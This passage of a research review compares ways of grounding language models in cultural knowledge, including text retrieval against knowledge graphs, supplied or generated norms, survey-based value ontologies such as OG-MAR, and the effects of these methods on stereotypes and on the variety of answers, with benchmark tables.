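
The same problem appears outside cultural questions. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on general questions in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, scoring answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. On questions that need only one fact, the model scored 64.78 out of 100 with text passages and 34.28 with triples alone. The graph contained only about 65 percent of the people, places and things that served as answers. Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) also found that the accuracy and completeness of the extracted triples can limit every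 later step.

Missing facts don't explain all the errors with top-k triples, though. Even when the search covered only the right article, top-k triples scored 77.84 percent, 12 points below the trained method using the same article's triples. Either the small model failed to use facts it was given, or training helped in some other way.

### The encoding matters more than the links

Poulenard and colleagues removed parts of the graph method to see which ones mattered:

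| What the model received with the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Connected triples as text | 73.10 |
| Top-k triples as text | 75.60 |
| Graph encoder's vector, no text | 86.13 |
| Simple average of node vectors, no text | 88.90 |
| Simple average and connected triples as text | 89.50 |
| Graph encoder's vector and connected triples as text | 89.71 |

Choosing connected triples gave slightly worse results than choosing the most similar ones. The simple average still goes through a trained network before it reaches the language model, but it ignores which nodes are linked. It did about as well as the graph encoder when the prompt also contained the triples, and better when the prompt left them out. The links therefore added almost nothing, although the trained vector added about 16 points.

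This is partly because the questions are single-hop. One fact from one article is enough to answer each of them, so there is little need to follow links. The graph may also have been badly fragmented. If each of the 135,000 edges is one triple, the 336,000 nodes form at least about 200,000 separate pieces, and a connected selection can't include nodes from more than one piece.

The trained vector's contribution is less clear. The graph method was trained on thousands of LatamQA questions, while the text and top-k methods had no training. Some of the gain may come from learning how the test works, such as how the correct answers a language model writes tend to differ from its wrong ones. In their tests of G-Retriever, He and colleagues controlled for this kind of effect. A trained prefix with no information about the graph raised Llama 2 7B from 40 to 63 percent on questions about the contents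 of pictures, and the full G-Retriever reached 81 percent. The LatamQA comparison has no such control. It also doesn't pair text passages with a trained prefix, a combination that might have widened text's lead.

The researchers also applied the networks trained on Spanish questions to 397 Portuguese articles on literature, without further training. The model scored 91.18 percent with the graph method, 93.20 with text and 53.40 unaided. They conclude that one trained encoding can serve several languages. But the prefix could also have mainly learned how to answer questions of this type. Portuguese is also close to Spanish, and the smaller graph was probably easier to search.

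### How much can a person inspect?

Text passages are longer than triples, but they led to better answers, and people can read them and trace them to an article just as well. This weakens the usual argument for a graph, which is that someone can read a triple, trace it to its source and correct it. With readable triples alone, the small model scored 75.60 percent in the main comparison, and the rest of the graph method's accuracy depends on a vector that nobody can read.

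He and colleagues asked models to name the nodes and edges that supported an answer, and checked 100 responses by hand. When a model received only a learned encoding of the graph, just 31 percent of the nodes and 12 percent of the edges it cited existed in the graph. In one example, it reported a deer in the bushes and cited a deer node, although the animal in the graph was an elephant. G-Retriever, which also puts the triples in the prompt as text, raised these figures to 77 and 76 percent. About a quarter of its citations were still false, so a reader can't rely on the model's account of its evidence.

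A system can instead record the evidence itself. In *Competency Questions as Executable Plans*, Barla and de Berardinis (2026) generated stories for museum visitors about Live Aid, the 1985 concerts for famine relief in Ethiopia. People write the questions that each story should answer, and fixed queries fetch the matching triples. Gemini 2.5 Flash then writes a few sentences from these triples, and the system logs which triples or text snippets support each sentence. If the system finds too little evidence, it omits that part of the story.

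An automatic check counted 71 to 76 percent of the stories' sentences as supported when the model received exact triples, and 66 to 76 percent when it also received short texts from news sites. With connected pieces of the graph, the figure was 12 to 33 percent, although these stories scored highest for cohesion. The check mostly matched words, and Barla and de Berardinis think it undercounts supported sentences that summarise several triples. They did not ask human readers to rate the stories.

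Correcting a triple in G-Retriever should change the vector, because the software computes a new vector for each question. But Poulenard and colleagues didn't test whether correcting a triple corrects the answer. They also trained the encoding for one language model and didn't try it with another. A developer who changes models would probably have to retrain the encoding, whereas text passages and written triples work with any model.

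### Other models and other questions

The researchers chose a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, so that it couldn't answer most of the questions without help. Larger models can answer many more. On the Latin American Spanish questions in the full LatamQA test, Karmim and colleagues found that Mistral's small model scored 78.5 percent unaided and its large one 85.4. The question sets differ, but the small Mistral model apparently did as well unaided as Qwen2.5-3B did with top-k triples. A graph would therefore have less room to improve a strong model's score.

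Larger models can still gain a lot from text. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models*, tested models on the culture of the Hakka people of Taiwan. On factual recall questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 76.55 to 96.69 percent when it could search a collection of Hakka texts. They didn't test a graph.

A weakness of both the Hakka and LatamQA tests is that researchers wrote the questions from the kind of material they then gave the model. Every LatamQA question is answered by an article in the store, but real users' questions often won't be. The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier, because a partly relevant triple can let the model rule out wrong options without containing the answer. Poulenard and colleagues think the format hides some of the damage done by extraction, and that the graph would fall further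 behind if the model had to write its own answers.

Gains are smaller when the questions and the store come from different sources. Kartiyasa, Cao and Li (2026, *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding*) collected 21,374 articles from Indonesian journals and had a model extract short factual statements about culture. They tested seven models on IndoCulture, the test of 11 provinces that Tonga and colleagues also used. The extracted statements raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points, compared with the 33 points that text added on LatamQA.

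These statements are ordinary sentences, so the study shows the effect of extraction without converting facts into triples. For five of the seven models, extracted statements worked better than the original journal passages, by up to 2.7 points. On Wikipedia, extraction helped three weaker models slightly but made the other four worse, by up to 2.2 points. Kartiyasa and colleagues suggest that journal articles contain a lot of argument and method that obscures the facts, whereas a Wikipedia article is already close to a list of facts. In one example, extraction from Wikipedia dropped some of the ingredients of a traditional snack. The LatamQA graph also came from Wikipedia, so extraction had little extraneous text to remove.

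Tonga and colleagues gave models either five separate triples or one path of linked triples from their graph. With English prompts, the two did about equally well on the Indonesian test, but paths did worse on the Arab one, by 0.8 points for English entries and 1.6 for Arabic. However, raters found English stories more culturally relevant when models were given a path than when they were given five MANGO statements, for all three models and all three countries. Some of that difference may come from the content, because GPT-4o wrote the paths and the older GPT-3.5 wrote MANGO.

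Links also help with questions that combine facts from several documents. On one such test in English, Han and colleagues found that text passages scored 60.04 and triples alone scored 25.02. The best result, 63.01, came from HippoRAG2, which uses a graph to find relevant passages and then gives the model the original text. Kartiyasa and colleagues tried something similar without a graph. They searched the extracted statements but gave the models the journal passages behind them. Five of the seven models did better when given the statements themselves.

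## Does supplying norms make a model's answers more appropriate?

A user who asks how to thank a host or correct a colleague wants advice that suits the place. Many different replies could be fine, whereas a question about which Mexican state the memela comes from has one right answer. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested models on 9,261 situations that call for such advice, from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host. The documented norm is not to open gifts immediately.

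The researchers varied what the prompt contained. Two other models then judged whether each piece of advice fitted the documented norm, and they agreed with human annotators about 86 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of fitting answers:

| The prompt contained | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| the country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
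| the norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| the country and the norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| the country and the opposite of the norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Supplying the norm along with the country raised the score by 21 to 34 points over supplying the country alone. This is close to a best case, because the prompt contained the same norm that the judges used for marking, whereas a real system has to find that norm first.

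Naming a country in the prompt affects a model's answer even when the prompt also states the norm. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted English-speaking countries such as the United States and Australia 22 to 26 points more often than it fitted other countries. Models were less likely to follow a stated norm that went against this default unless the prompt also named a country where the norm might hold.

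### A wrong norm is worse than none

In the last row of the table, the prompt for the Indonesian party included the false norm that people open gifts immediately. All three models did worse with false norms like this one than with no cultural information.

Llama and Gemma often gave fitting advice when the prompt contained only the country. In those cases, adding the false norm reduced the share of fitting answers to 25.5 percent for Llama and 17.6 percent for Gemma. When Arif and colleagues blocked the models from using the norm's words in their answers, the shares rose to 88.9 and 85.7 percent. The models could therefore still produce fitting advice, but they followed the prompt instead.

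How far the models followed a false norm depended on how the prompt presented it. On a smaller sample, Qwen gave appropriate advice 48 percent of the time when the prompt simply stated the norm, 86 percent when the prompt attributed it to hearsay, and 5 percent when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs. Llama and Gemma scored 6.5 and 7.5 percent with the guide. An entry from a cultural knowledge base probably looks more like a guide than like hearsay, so a model is unlikely to catch the knowledge base's mistakes.

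Training can make models less likely to accept the norms they are given. Training on examples that corrected false norms raised the share of appropriate answers to between 85 and 93 percent when the models were given a false norm, even for countries absent from the training. It also made the models 5 to 7 points worse at following true norms. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may reject a person's description of a real custom of their own community.

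### How much do larger models need the help?

The largest of those three models has 27 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models know far more. *CultureForest* tested several commercial models from 2025 and early 2026. Each question depends on three norms, and models answered it in three formats. They picked the best of four options, then judged each option separately as appropriate or not, then gave advice with no options to look at. A small model trained for the purpose estimated how often the written advice followed each norm. The table gives percentages:

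| Model | Picked the best option | Judged all four options correctly | Followed strict norms in written advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 53.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 50.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6 | 52.2 | 69.4 |

A multiple-choice score above 90 percent is therefore a poor guide to the advice a user would get. The written advice broke a strict norm less than 1 percent of the time. Most of the rest was neutral, neither following nor breaking the norm. A neutral answer may be harmless, but it doesn't help a visitor who needs to know the custom.

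Supplying the three relevant norms raised scores when models judged each option separately. The gain was about the same for each of the large models, so their ranking hardly changed. Among Qwen models, the gain grew with model size at first and then levelled off. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the large models, even though it scored lowest on a separate check of norm knowledge.

Models do worst when a request gives no sign that a norm is at stake. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories for *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*. In China, for example, a green hat is a bad present because it implies that a man's wife is unfaithful. The researchers asked about each taboo directly and also hid it in an ordinary request. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70.9 percent of the direct questions correctly, but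 gave an offensive answer to 87.0 percent of the requests with a hidden taboo.

That rate can't be compared with the 1 percent in *CultureForest*, because the researchers wrote these requests as traps and kept only those that two models judged effective. But the requests do show why any store of norms can be hard to search. A user who asks for help choosing a hat won't mention adultery, and the system still has to find the relevant entry.

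### A merged store against web search

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether the information a model needs could be retrieved from a large store of cultural knowledge. They built the store by merging four collections, which gave them about 468,000 short texts. CultureAtlas supplied 239,376 summaries of Wikipedia articles, and Cube, a list of dishes, artworks and landmarks in eight countries, supplied 198,896 texts. CultureBank supplied 22,990 descriptions of behaviour, and SeeGULL, a collection of national stereotypes, supplied 6,871 sentences.

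Much of this material was unlikely to help anyone behave well. One Cube entry states that *Manihot esculenta*, the scientific name for cassava, is from Brazilian cuisine, and one CultureAtlas entry describes a satirical German political party. CultureBank, the only one of the four sources built around behaviour in particular situations, made up about 5 percent of the store.

For each question, the software retrieved the five closest texts from the store. In some runs, the model discarded any texts it classified as irrelevant before answering. The researchers tested three small models from 2024: Gemini, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. They compared the models' answers using the store with their answers using no aid. They also compared the store with Google search, which they could connect only to Gemini.

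One test used about 34,000 English questions from a larger set called BLEnD, on everyday life in ten countries, such as which fruit is most popular. The other, NormAd, has about 2,600 short stories. In one, Bob opens a gift in front of the friend who brought it, and the model has to decide whether this is acceptable in a given country. Some versions also state a value that the characters should respect. The best method differed by model:

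| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | web search | store, all five texts | store with relevance check, or no aid |
| Norms, given the country | web search | store with relevance check | store with relevance check |
| Norms, given the country and a value | web search | no aid | no clear difference |

Search improved Gemini's results on all three tests, while the store's effect was less consistent. With the best way of using the store, the three models answered an average of 80.5 percent of the everyday questions correctly, which was not significantly better than with no aid (p = 0.09). But on the norm stories, the models did better on average with the store and a relevance check than with no aid.

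The store helped least where it had few relevant entries. On questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3 percent without aid, 62.9 percent with the best store setting and 74.2 percent with search, so the store provided less than a fifth of the improvement that search did. About 19 percent of CultureAtlas entries and 25 percent of CultureBank entries concern the United States, about which models already answer questions well. Merging collections that share this bias enlarges the store but does little to improve answers about Ethiopia.

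For the norm stories, the store often returned a text about the right country but the wrong situation, or about the right situation in another country. These texts could lead the model to a wrong answer. The relevance check reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

### Which norm applies?

A search engine ranks texts by how similar they are to the request, but the norm a person needs may share no words with it. In Zhang and colleagues' sunscreen example, the norm concerns clothing, but a search for "sunscreen" is likely to find texts about skin and sunshine. To find that norm, the system must infer that the user will be outdoors, in public and perhaps lightly dressed.

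Zhang and colleagues give this task to a separate model, the norm generator. It writes up to three norms for the request, and a second model, the responder, reads them and writes the answer. Leaving out the prompt templates, the two steps are:

n = G(x)

y = R(x, n)

Here x is the user's request, G is the generator, n is the set of norms it generates, R is the responder and y is the answer. The responder is frozen, meaning its weights don't change, so the same generator can be used with many responders.

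The researchers trained the generator, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these norms into 1,290 short scenes in which a person has followed the norm, broken it, or not yet acted. The generator had to name the norm in each scene, which teaches it not to infer what people there expect from what one person does.

Two scores measure the responder's answers. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, lists every claim about norms in an answer and compares each with a reference norm for that question. The norm hit rate is the share of answers with at least one matching claim. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that match, averaged over all answers. An answer with five claims, one of which matches, counts as a hit and has a faithfulness of 20 percent.

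The responder in the main experiment was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It answered 483 questions from SafeWorld, a test of cultural advice, and 1,885 questions based on CultureBank entries:

| Norms given to the responder | SafeWorld hit rate | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank hit rate | CultureBank faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| Retrieved by matching words | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 |
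| Retrieved by similar meaning | 49.1 | 27.8 | 50.1 | 15.4 |
| Written by the untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| Written by the untrained generator after three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 |
| Written by the trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

On CultureBank, retrieved norms reduced the hit rate from 81.3 to 45.3 or 50.1 percent. However, the software searched 2,016 statements taken from the generator's own training examples, not CultureBank, and always supplied the closest three. The right norm was probably missing for most questions, so the result measures the harm done by irrelevant norms. Retrieval from a store that contained the right entry might do much better.

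The hit rate fell sharply even though the prompt warned the responder that the retrieved norms might be irrelevant or concern another country. One explanation is that the responder became more cautious and made fewer claims, so it had fewer chances of a hit. The scores fit this explanation, since among answers with a hit, the share of claims that matched was about 21 percent without norms and about 30 percent with retrieved ones.

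The trained generator's 81.6 percent on CultureBank is almost the same as the responder's 81.3 percent without help, but faithfulness rose from 17.2 to 28.1 percent. The answers mentioned the reference norm no more often, but a larger share of their claims matched it.

The gains on SafeWorld are larger: 20 points from the untrained generator and another 4 from training. But for 407 of the 483 questions, the generator was told in its instructions that the behaviour described had violated a norm, while the unaided responder was not. The generator could pass this hint on through the norms it wrote, so some of the 20-point gain may come from the hint.

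Stronger models also gain less. With the trained generator's help, the SafeWorld hit rate rose by 36.4 points for a Qwen responder with 0.8 billion parameters and by 13.5 points for one with 27 billion. A developer can also use a large model as the generator without training it. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the generator, the 4-billion-parameter responder reached a hit rate of 84.3 percent, compared with 76.8 percent with the trained generator, but faithfulness was lower, at 49.4 percent.

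### People check fifty scenarios

Zhang and colleagues had two annotators score the answers to 50 of the SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had written them. The annotators' average scores were:

| System | Norm hit rate | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Responder without norms | 51.0 | 27.5 |
| Responder trained on model-written answers | 55.0 | 36.5 |
| Responder with norms from the trained generator | 73.0 | 45.8 |
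| Responder with norms from the untrained generator after three examples | 75.0 | 47.6 |

The human participants confirmed that generated norms help. The hit rate was 22 points higher with the trained generator than with no norms (95 percent confidence interval: 9 to 35 points).

Hand checks of answers to 50 questions did not confirm that training the generator is worthwhile. Three examples in the prompt gave a hit rate 2 points higher than training on 1,290 examples, but the interval ran from 14 points in favour of the prompt examples to 10 points in favour of training. In the judge's scores, the trained generator led by 2.7 points across all 483 questions and by 6.7 on CultureBank, but nobody checked the CultureBank answers by hand. A developer who wants norms in the prompt could reasonably begin with three good examples and train a generator only if a larger human comparison showed a benefit.

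The annotators and the judge mostly agreed about which claims matched. The largest gap was for the trained responder, whose hit rate was 64 percent according to the judge and 55 percent according to the annotators. The judge was less consistent about faithfulness than about hits. When the researchers ran it twice on the same SafeWorld answers, its hit decisions were the same 93 percent of the time, but its faithfulness scores were exactly the same only about 60 percent of the time.

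The annotators and the judge compared answers with the same reference norms, so their agreement about which answers match doesn't show that the norms are correct. For example, CultureBank has an entry saying that tipping is uncommon in Australia, but only half of the comments behind it agreed. An answer that described tipping as normal in some Australian restaurants would get no credit for that claim under this entry, even if it was true. *The Culture Within* and *CultureForest* both take their norms from one website, the Cultural Atlas, so its account of a country determines what counts as appropriate in both tests.

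The hit rate also rewards answers that list many customs, since only one has to match. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with references, not whether a community would endorse the answer or a user would benefit from it.

### Can grounding encourage stereotypes?

Material that helps a model answer questions about a country can also make it more likely to generalise about its people. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested this with about 4,600 questions such as "I know a person who is a fighter." The model could choose Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese, or enter a question mark for "unsure". Only the question mark counted as correct, because being a fighter is no evidence of nationality.

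Gemini did best on this test with no aid and much worse with web search. The researchers suggest that retrieved web pages can make a stereotype look like a fact. The search system may also have searched for answers to every question, including those that didn't deserve one.

The store did less damage, although it contained thousands of stereotypes. Gemini still did fairly well with it, and one way of using the store avoided stereotypes better than no aid, on average across the three models. The wording may have helped, because each SeeGULL entry labels its claim as a stereotype, in the form "One stereotype of Japanese is conventional". The researchers did not test a version without that label.

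Retrieval reduced stereotyping in another study. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave Llama 3 8B passages from Wikipedia or a general web crawl and measured how strongly it preferred stereotyped words to alternatives. Its bias score for nationality was 3.02 without retrieval, 2.42 with Wikipedia passages and 2.70 with web passages. Scores fell for nine of the ten kinds of bias they measured, all except bias about social and economic status.

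The two studies are compatible. Parihar and Cheng searched fixed collections of ordinary text, where many passages probably had nothing to do with the stereotype. A live web search for a trait and four nationalities is more likely to find pages that repeat the stereotype. The effect of grounding therefore seems to depend on what the search returns.

The effect may also depend on how the model uses the material. When Parihar and Cheng asked the model to reason step by step before answering, its overall bias score with retrieval rose from about 2.3 to between 3.4 and 3.5. Without retrieval, reasoning barely changed the score. They tested only small, older models and ran each experiment once. But many newer models reason before they answer, so combining retrieval with reasoning is worth testing on them.

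### Knowing about a culture and writing from within it

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also asked people whether grounding improved Gemini's writing. They turned ten of the test questions into requests for stories set in each of the ten countries. For example, the gift question became a request for a story about someone bringing a socially acceptable gift when visiting a friend for dinner. Gemini wrote the stories without aid, with the store, and with web search.

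Nine people from each country each read 30 stories set in their own country, without knowing which method had produced them, and scored how culturally informed each story was from 0 to 4. The average scores for the three methods did not differ significantly (F = 0.18, p = 0.827). There was also no sign that any method worked better for some countries than for others (p = 0.651).

A lack of ratings is unlikely to explain this result. The researchers calculated that the study had at least a 99.8 percent chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.2, usually considered between small and medium. A smaller benefit could still exist. The average rating for search was also artificially low because Gemini sometimes summarised its search results instead of telling a story, and raters marked these responses down.

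In a study by Tonga and colleagues, other raters did notice a benefit in English stories written by models. Those stories were only five sentences long, so a single supplied custom could fill much of the text. The study also used different models and gave them material written for the country concerned, whereas Gemini received whatever the search found.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues explain their result by separating two abilities. One is knowing facts about a culture, which multiple-choice questions measure and retrieval can improve. The other, which they call cultural fluency, is writing like someone with first-hand experience of the culture. A list of facts can supply the dishes that belong to a Sunday lunch in Mexico, but a writer at home there also knows what the family would argue about and which details nobody would bother to mention. The 2026 tests with reference norms check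 only whether an answer follows or mentions a norm, so they don't measure cultural fluency.

Three of the Mexican stories are about a meal shared by people of different ages. In the unaided story, a grandmother gathers her family for a "traditional cenaduría", although the word means a place that sells supper. The story written with the store has carne asada, guacamole and a guessing game. The one written with search has sweet bread, green enchiladas and pozole, a thick soup. The supplied texts seem to have added local detail, but the stories are otherwise much alike. All three have characters named Miguel and Sofia and describe the gathering as a "testament" to the strength of the family.

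## Can survey answers be turned into a map of a country's values?

In one sense the map already exists. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel placed countries on a chart according to their average answers to ten survey questions, as *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) describes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects attitudes to religion, authority and national pride. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. Countries close together on the chart gave similar answers on average. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that neither axis measures progress.

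An average hides disagreement. Two countries get the same score if everyone in one answers 5 on a ten-point scale and half the people in the other answer 1 and half answer 9. A knowledge base built from survey answers has the same problem whenever it reduces a country to one value.

### Who answers the survey

Most of this work uses the World Values Survey, which Inglehart started in 1981 and which runs about every five years. The round that began in 2017 was meant to represent all adults living in each country, whatever their citizenship or language. Each national team had to draw a representative sample equivalent to at least 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million inhabitants and 1,500 in large, diverse ones such as India. Interviewers, mostly face to face, ask about subjects such as family, religion, trust, politics and migration. The current round began in January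 2024, and the World Values Survey (2025) hopes to cover more than 80 countries.

A representative sample avoids the main weakness of CultureBank, whose contributors posted because something had surprised them. It also shows what share of people gave each answer. But the survey covers opinions, so it can't supply an entry on a custom such as tipping. National teams don't have to translate the questionnaire into languages that less than 15 percent of the population speaks, so speakers of those languages may have to answer in a second language.

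### From individual answers to a network of values

*Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces OG-MAR, a system that predicts how a particular person would answer a question. It combines the survey answers of similar people with an ontology of values.

The ontology starts from the 12 domains the World Values Survey uses to sort its questions, such as religious values and perceptions of migration. Two PhD researchers in social science and five undergraduates divided these into finer categories. The categories under religious values included religious importance, religious identity and religious exclusivism. The paper describes 76 fine-grained categories but lists 64, so the 76 seems to include the 12 domains.

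OpenAI's o4-mini then summarised each respondent's answers in about 50 tokens per class. A summary might begin "Strongly values family". The model's instructions were to use only that respondent's answers. The survey data covered 94,728 people in 64 countries.

To link the classes, the researchers wrote competency questions, which are questions an ontology should be able to answer. One was how the classes under ethical values influence those under perceptions of corruption. They gave the language model each question with one respondent's survey answers, and the model proposed relations that might hold in general. They used 120 respondents, 20 from each of six world regions.

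The seven reviewers split into two groups, and each group selected the relations it found plausible. The groups then compared their selections and dropped any relation they still disagreed about. The final ontology has 150 relations, including these:

(Religious Exclusivism; severely undermines; Outgroup Tolerance)

(Generalized Trust; fundamentally underpins; Outgroup Tolerance)

(Immigration Effects Perception; significantly reduces; Generalized Trust)

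All three are causal claims, but a survey that questions each person once can show only that two attitudes tend to occur together. The last triple is also unclear, because people who think immigration does good also have a "perception" of its effects, and there is no obvious reason why that view should make them less trusting. The same 150 relations apply to every country, so if religious exclusivism goes with intolerance in one country but not in another, the ontology cannot record the difference.

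### How OG-MAR reaches an answer

Suppose the question is whether a 40-year-old teacher in Kenya would accept immigrants as neighbours. A classifier first picks the likely domains. The system then selects the three classes closest to the question, which might include outgroup tolerance, and up to three relations for each class. It also finds the five survey respondents whose demographic descriptions most resemble the teacher's.

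The language model next plays each of those five people in turn. Each simulated respondent, or persona, receives the relations, the real respondent's demographics and the relevant summaries, then chooses an answer and gives at least 250 words of reasoning. Finally, the model judges the five responses and picks the answer with the best-supported reasoning, counting votes only when the case is close.

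Seo and colleagues tested OG-MAR on 2,000 cases from six other surveys, reducing most questions to a choice between two sides, such as agree and disagree. They compared it with five alternatives: an unaided prompt, a prompt that assigns a cultural role, a vote over repeated answers, a debate between models, and ValuesRAG, which retrieves survey evidence without an ontology. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the best alternative for that survey and model, followed by OG-MAR's, in percent:

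| Survey region | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen 2.5 | EXAONE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 61.3 / 62.1 | 60.8 / 62.5 | 55.4 / 59.0 | 57.1 / 60.8 |
| United States | 55.9 / 54.8 | 53.8 / 54.9 | 52.2 / 53.3 | 55.2 / 56.4 |
| China | 60.1 / 65.1 | 66.7 / 70.2 | 47.0 / 52.2 | 58.3 / 63.1 |
| India | 65.7 / 61.9 | 63.4 / 70.1 | 74.5 / 66.0 | 67.7 / 78.1 |
| Africa | 56.5 / 53.9 | 54.7 / 57.0 | 50.1 / 51.8 | 50.0 / 50.5 |
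| Latin America and Caribbean | 60.9 / 62.7 | 62.7 / 63.9 | 52.7 / 60.1 | 59.1 / 70.2 |

OG-MAR did best in 20 of the 24 comparisons. ValuesRAG had the best average among the alternatives for every model, and OG-MAR beat it by 0.5 to 6.9 points. However, random guessing gets about 50 percent on a question with two possible answers, and many of these scores are not far above that. The researchers also didn't test the simplest rule, predicting that everyone gives their country's majority answer. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of OG-MAR's accuracy comes from information about the person beyond where they live.

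The classifier is one weak point. It nearly always picked the right domain for questions from the World Values Survey, but on the other surveys its first choice was right only 34 to 54 percent of the time. When the system starts from the wrong domain, it retrieves relations that have little to do with the question.

### How much of the gain comes from the ontology?

Seo and colleagues changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Five personas worked better than one, three or ten, and going from five to ten lowered scores by 2 to 7 points. In another version, a single judge received the same relations and summaries but answered without personas. Its average accuracy was 0.2 points lower for GPT-4o mini and 3 to 7 points lower for the other models. On the American survey, the single judge did better with all four models. But its scores there match 26, 27, 28 and 29 correct answers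 out of 45, so the test may have been very small.

They also varied the number of relations from one to nine and found that three was usually close to the best choice. They never tested the method without any relations, so they did not directly measure what the ontology adds.

A rough estimate is possible from the scores they did publish. The single judge has survey evidence and the ontology but no personas, while ValuesRAG has survey evidence and neither of the other two. Their average scores were:

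| Model | ValuesRAG | Single judge with ontology | Full OG-MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 57.3 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 63.2 |

For three of the four models, the judge with the ontology did about as well as ValuesRAG. This suggests that most of OG-MAR's gain comes from simulating several people, although the two methods also differ in other ways. That would fit the results on Latin American culture, where the links in a graph also added almost nothing. Nine experts who read OG-MAR's reasoning rated the relevance of the retrieved relations 3.64 out of 5 on average.

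### When the most common answer becomes the norm

OG-MAR can predict different answers for two Kenyans. Wang and colleagues instead give each country one set of norms, which a model derives from survey results. They covered 18 countries and used five questions on each of 13 topics. In one version, they gave the model only the most common answer to each question, and in another, all the answers in order of popularity.

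A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters scored 65.6 out of 100 for alignment without norms, 68.2 with norms from the most common answers, and 65.9 with norms from the ranked answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra answers acted as noise. But their score rewards only the majority answer, so information about minority answers was unlikely to raise it. A ranking also records disagreement poorly, because it looks the same whether people split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

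In one of their examples, the model had to say, as an American, whether it would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. Before training, it appealed to compassion and said it would not. After training with norms, it said it would object, which was the majority's answer, and wrote that growing up in the United States had influenced it. Some Americans hold the first view, but the test marks it as wrong.

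Suppose that 55 percent of people in country X choose answer A and 45 percent choose B. The entry "people in X believe A" misdescribes 45 percent of them. Suppose also that the shares are the other way round in country Y, whose entry becomes "people in Y believe B". The two entries make the countries look like opposites. But the chance that two people picked at random from X agree is

0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505

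and the chance that someone from X agrees with someone from Y is

(0.55 × 0.45) + (0.45 × 0.55) = 0.495

Coming from the same country makes agreement only one percentage point more likely.

Tests that score a model person by person can favor one that ignores minorities. With the same numbers, a model that always answers A for people in X is right for 55 percent of them. A model that answers A 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent of the time reproduces the population's split exactly, but without further information about each person it is right only 50.5 percent of the time.

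### Training that flattens the answers

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured how training models on survey answers affects the variety of their responses. They trained six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then asked the models to answer 31 questions as other respondents, describing each respondent by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

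Their two measures use the same notion of similarity. For questions with ordered answers, such as degrees of trust, the similarity of two answers is

1 − (steps between the answers ÷ (number of options − 1))

For other questions, similarity is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer for a persona and the real person's answer. Diversity is the average of 1 minus the similarity between the model's answers for personas from different countries. The researchers multiply both by 100. Real people's answers have a diversity of 37.9.

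Training raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity fell sharply, and the models chose the most common human answer more often:

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Majority answers before (%) | Majority answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 40.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 40.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 41.6 | 56.5 |
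| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 40.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 38.5 | 52.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40.2 | 54.8 |

Among real people, 50 percent of answers matched the most common answer to the question. Their answers covered an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the trained models' answers covered between 1.1 and 1.7.

Part of this collapse may come from the test. The researchers had the models give their single most likely answer for each persona. A model that had learned the exact shares in country X, but had no other information about a person, would still answer A every time. If every country split 55 to 45 in the same direction, that model's diversity would be zero, although it had lost no information about the minority. Sampling many answers for each persona would better show what the model has learned.

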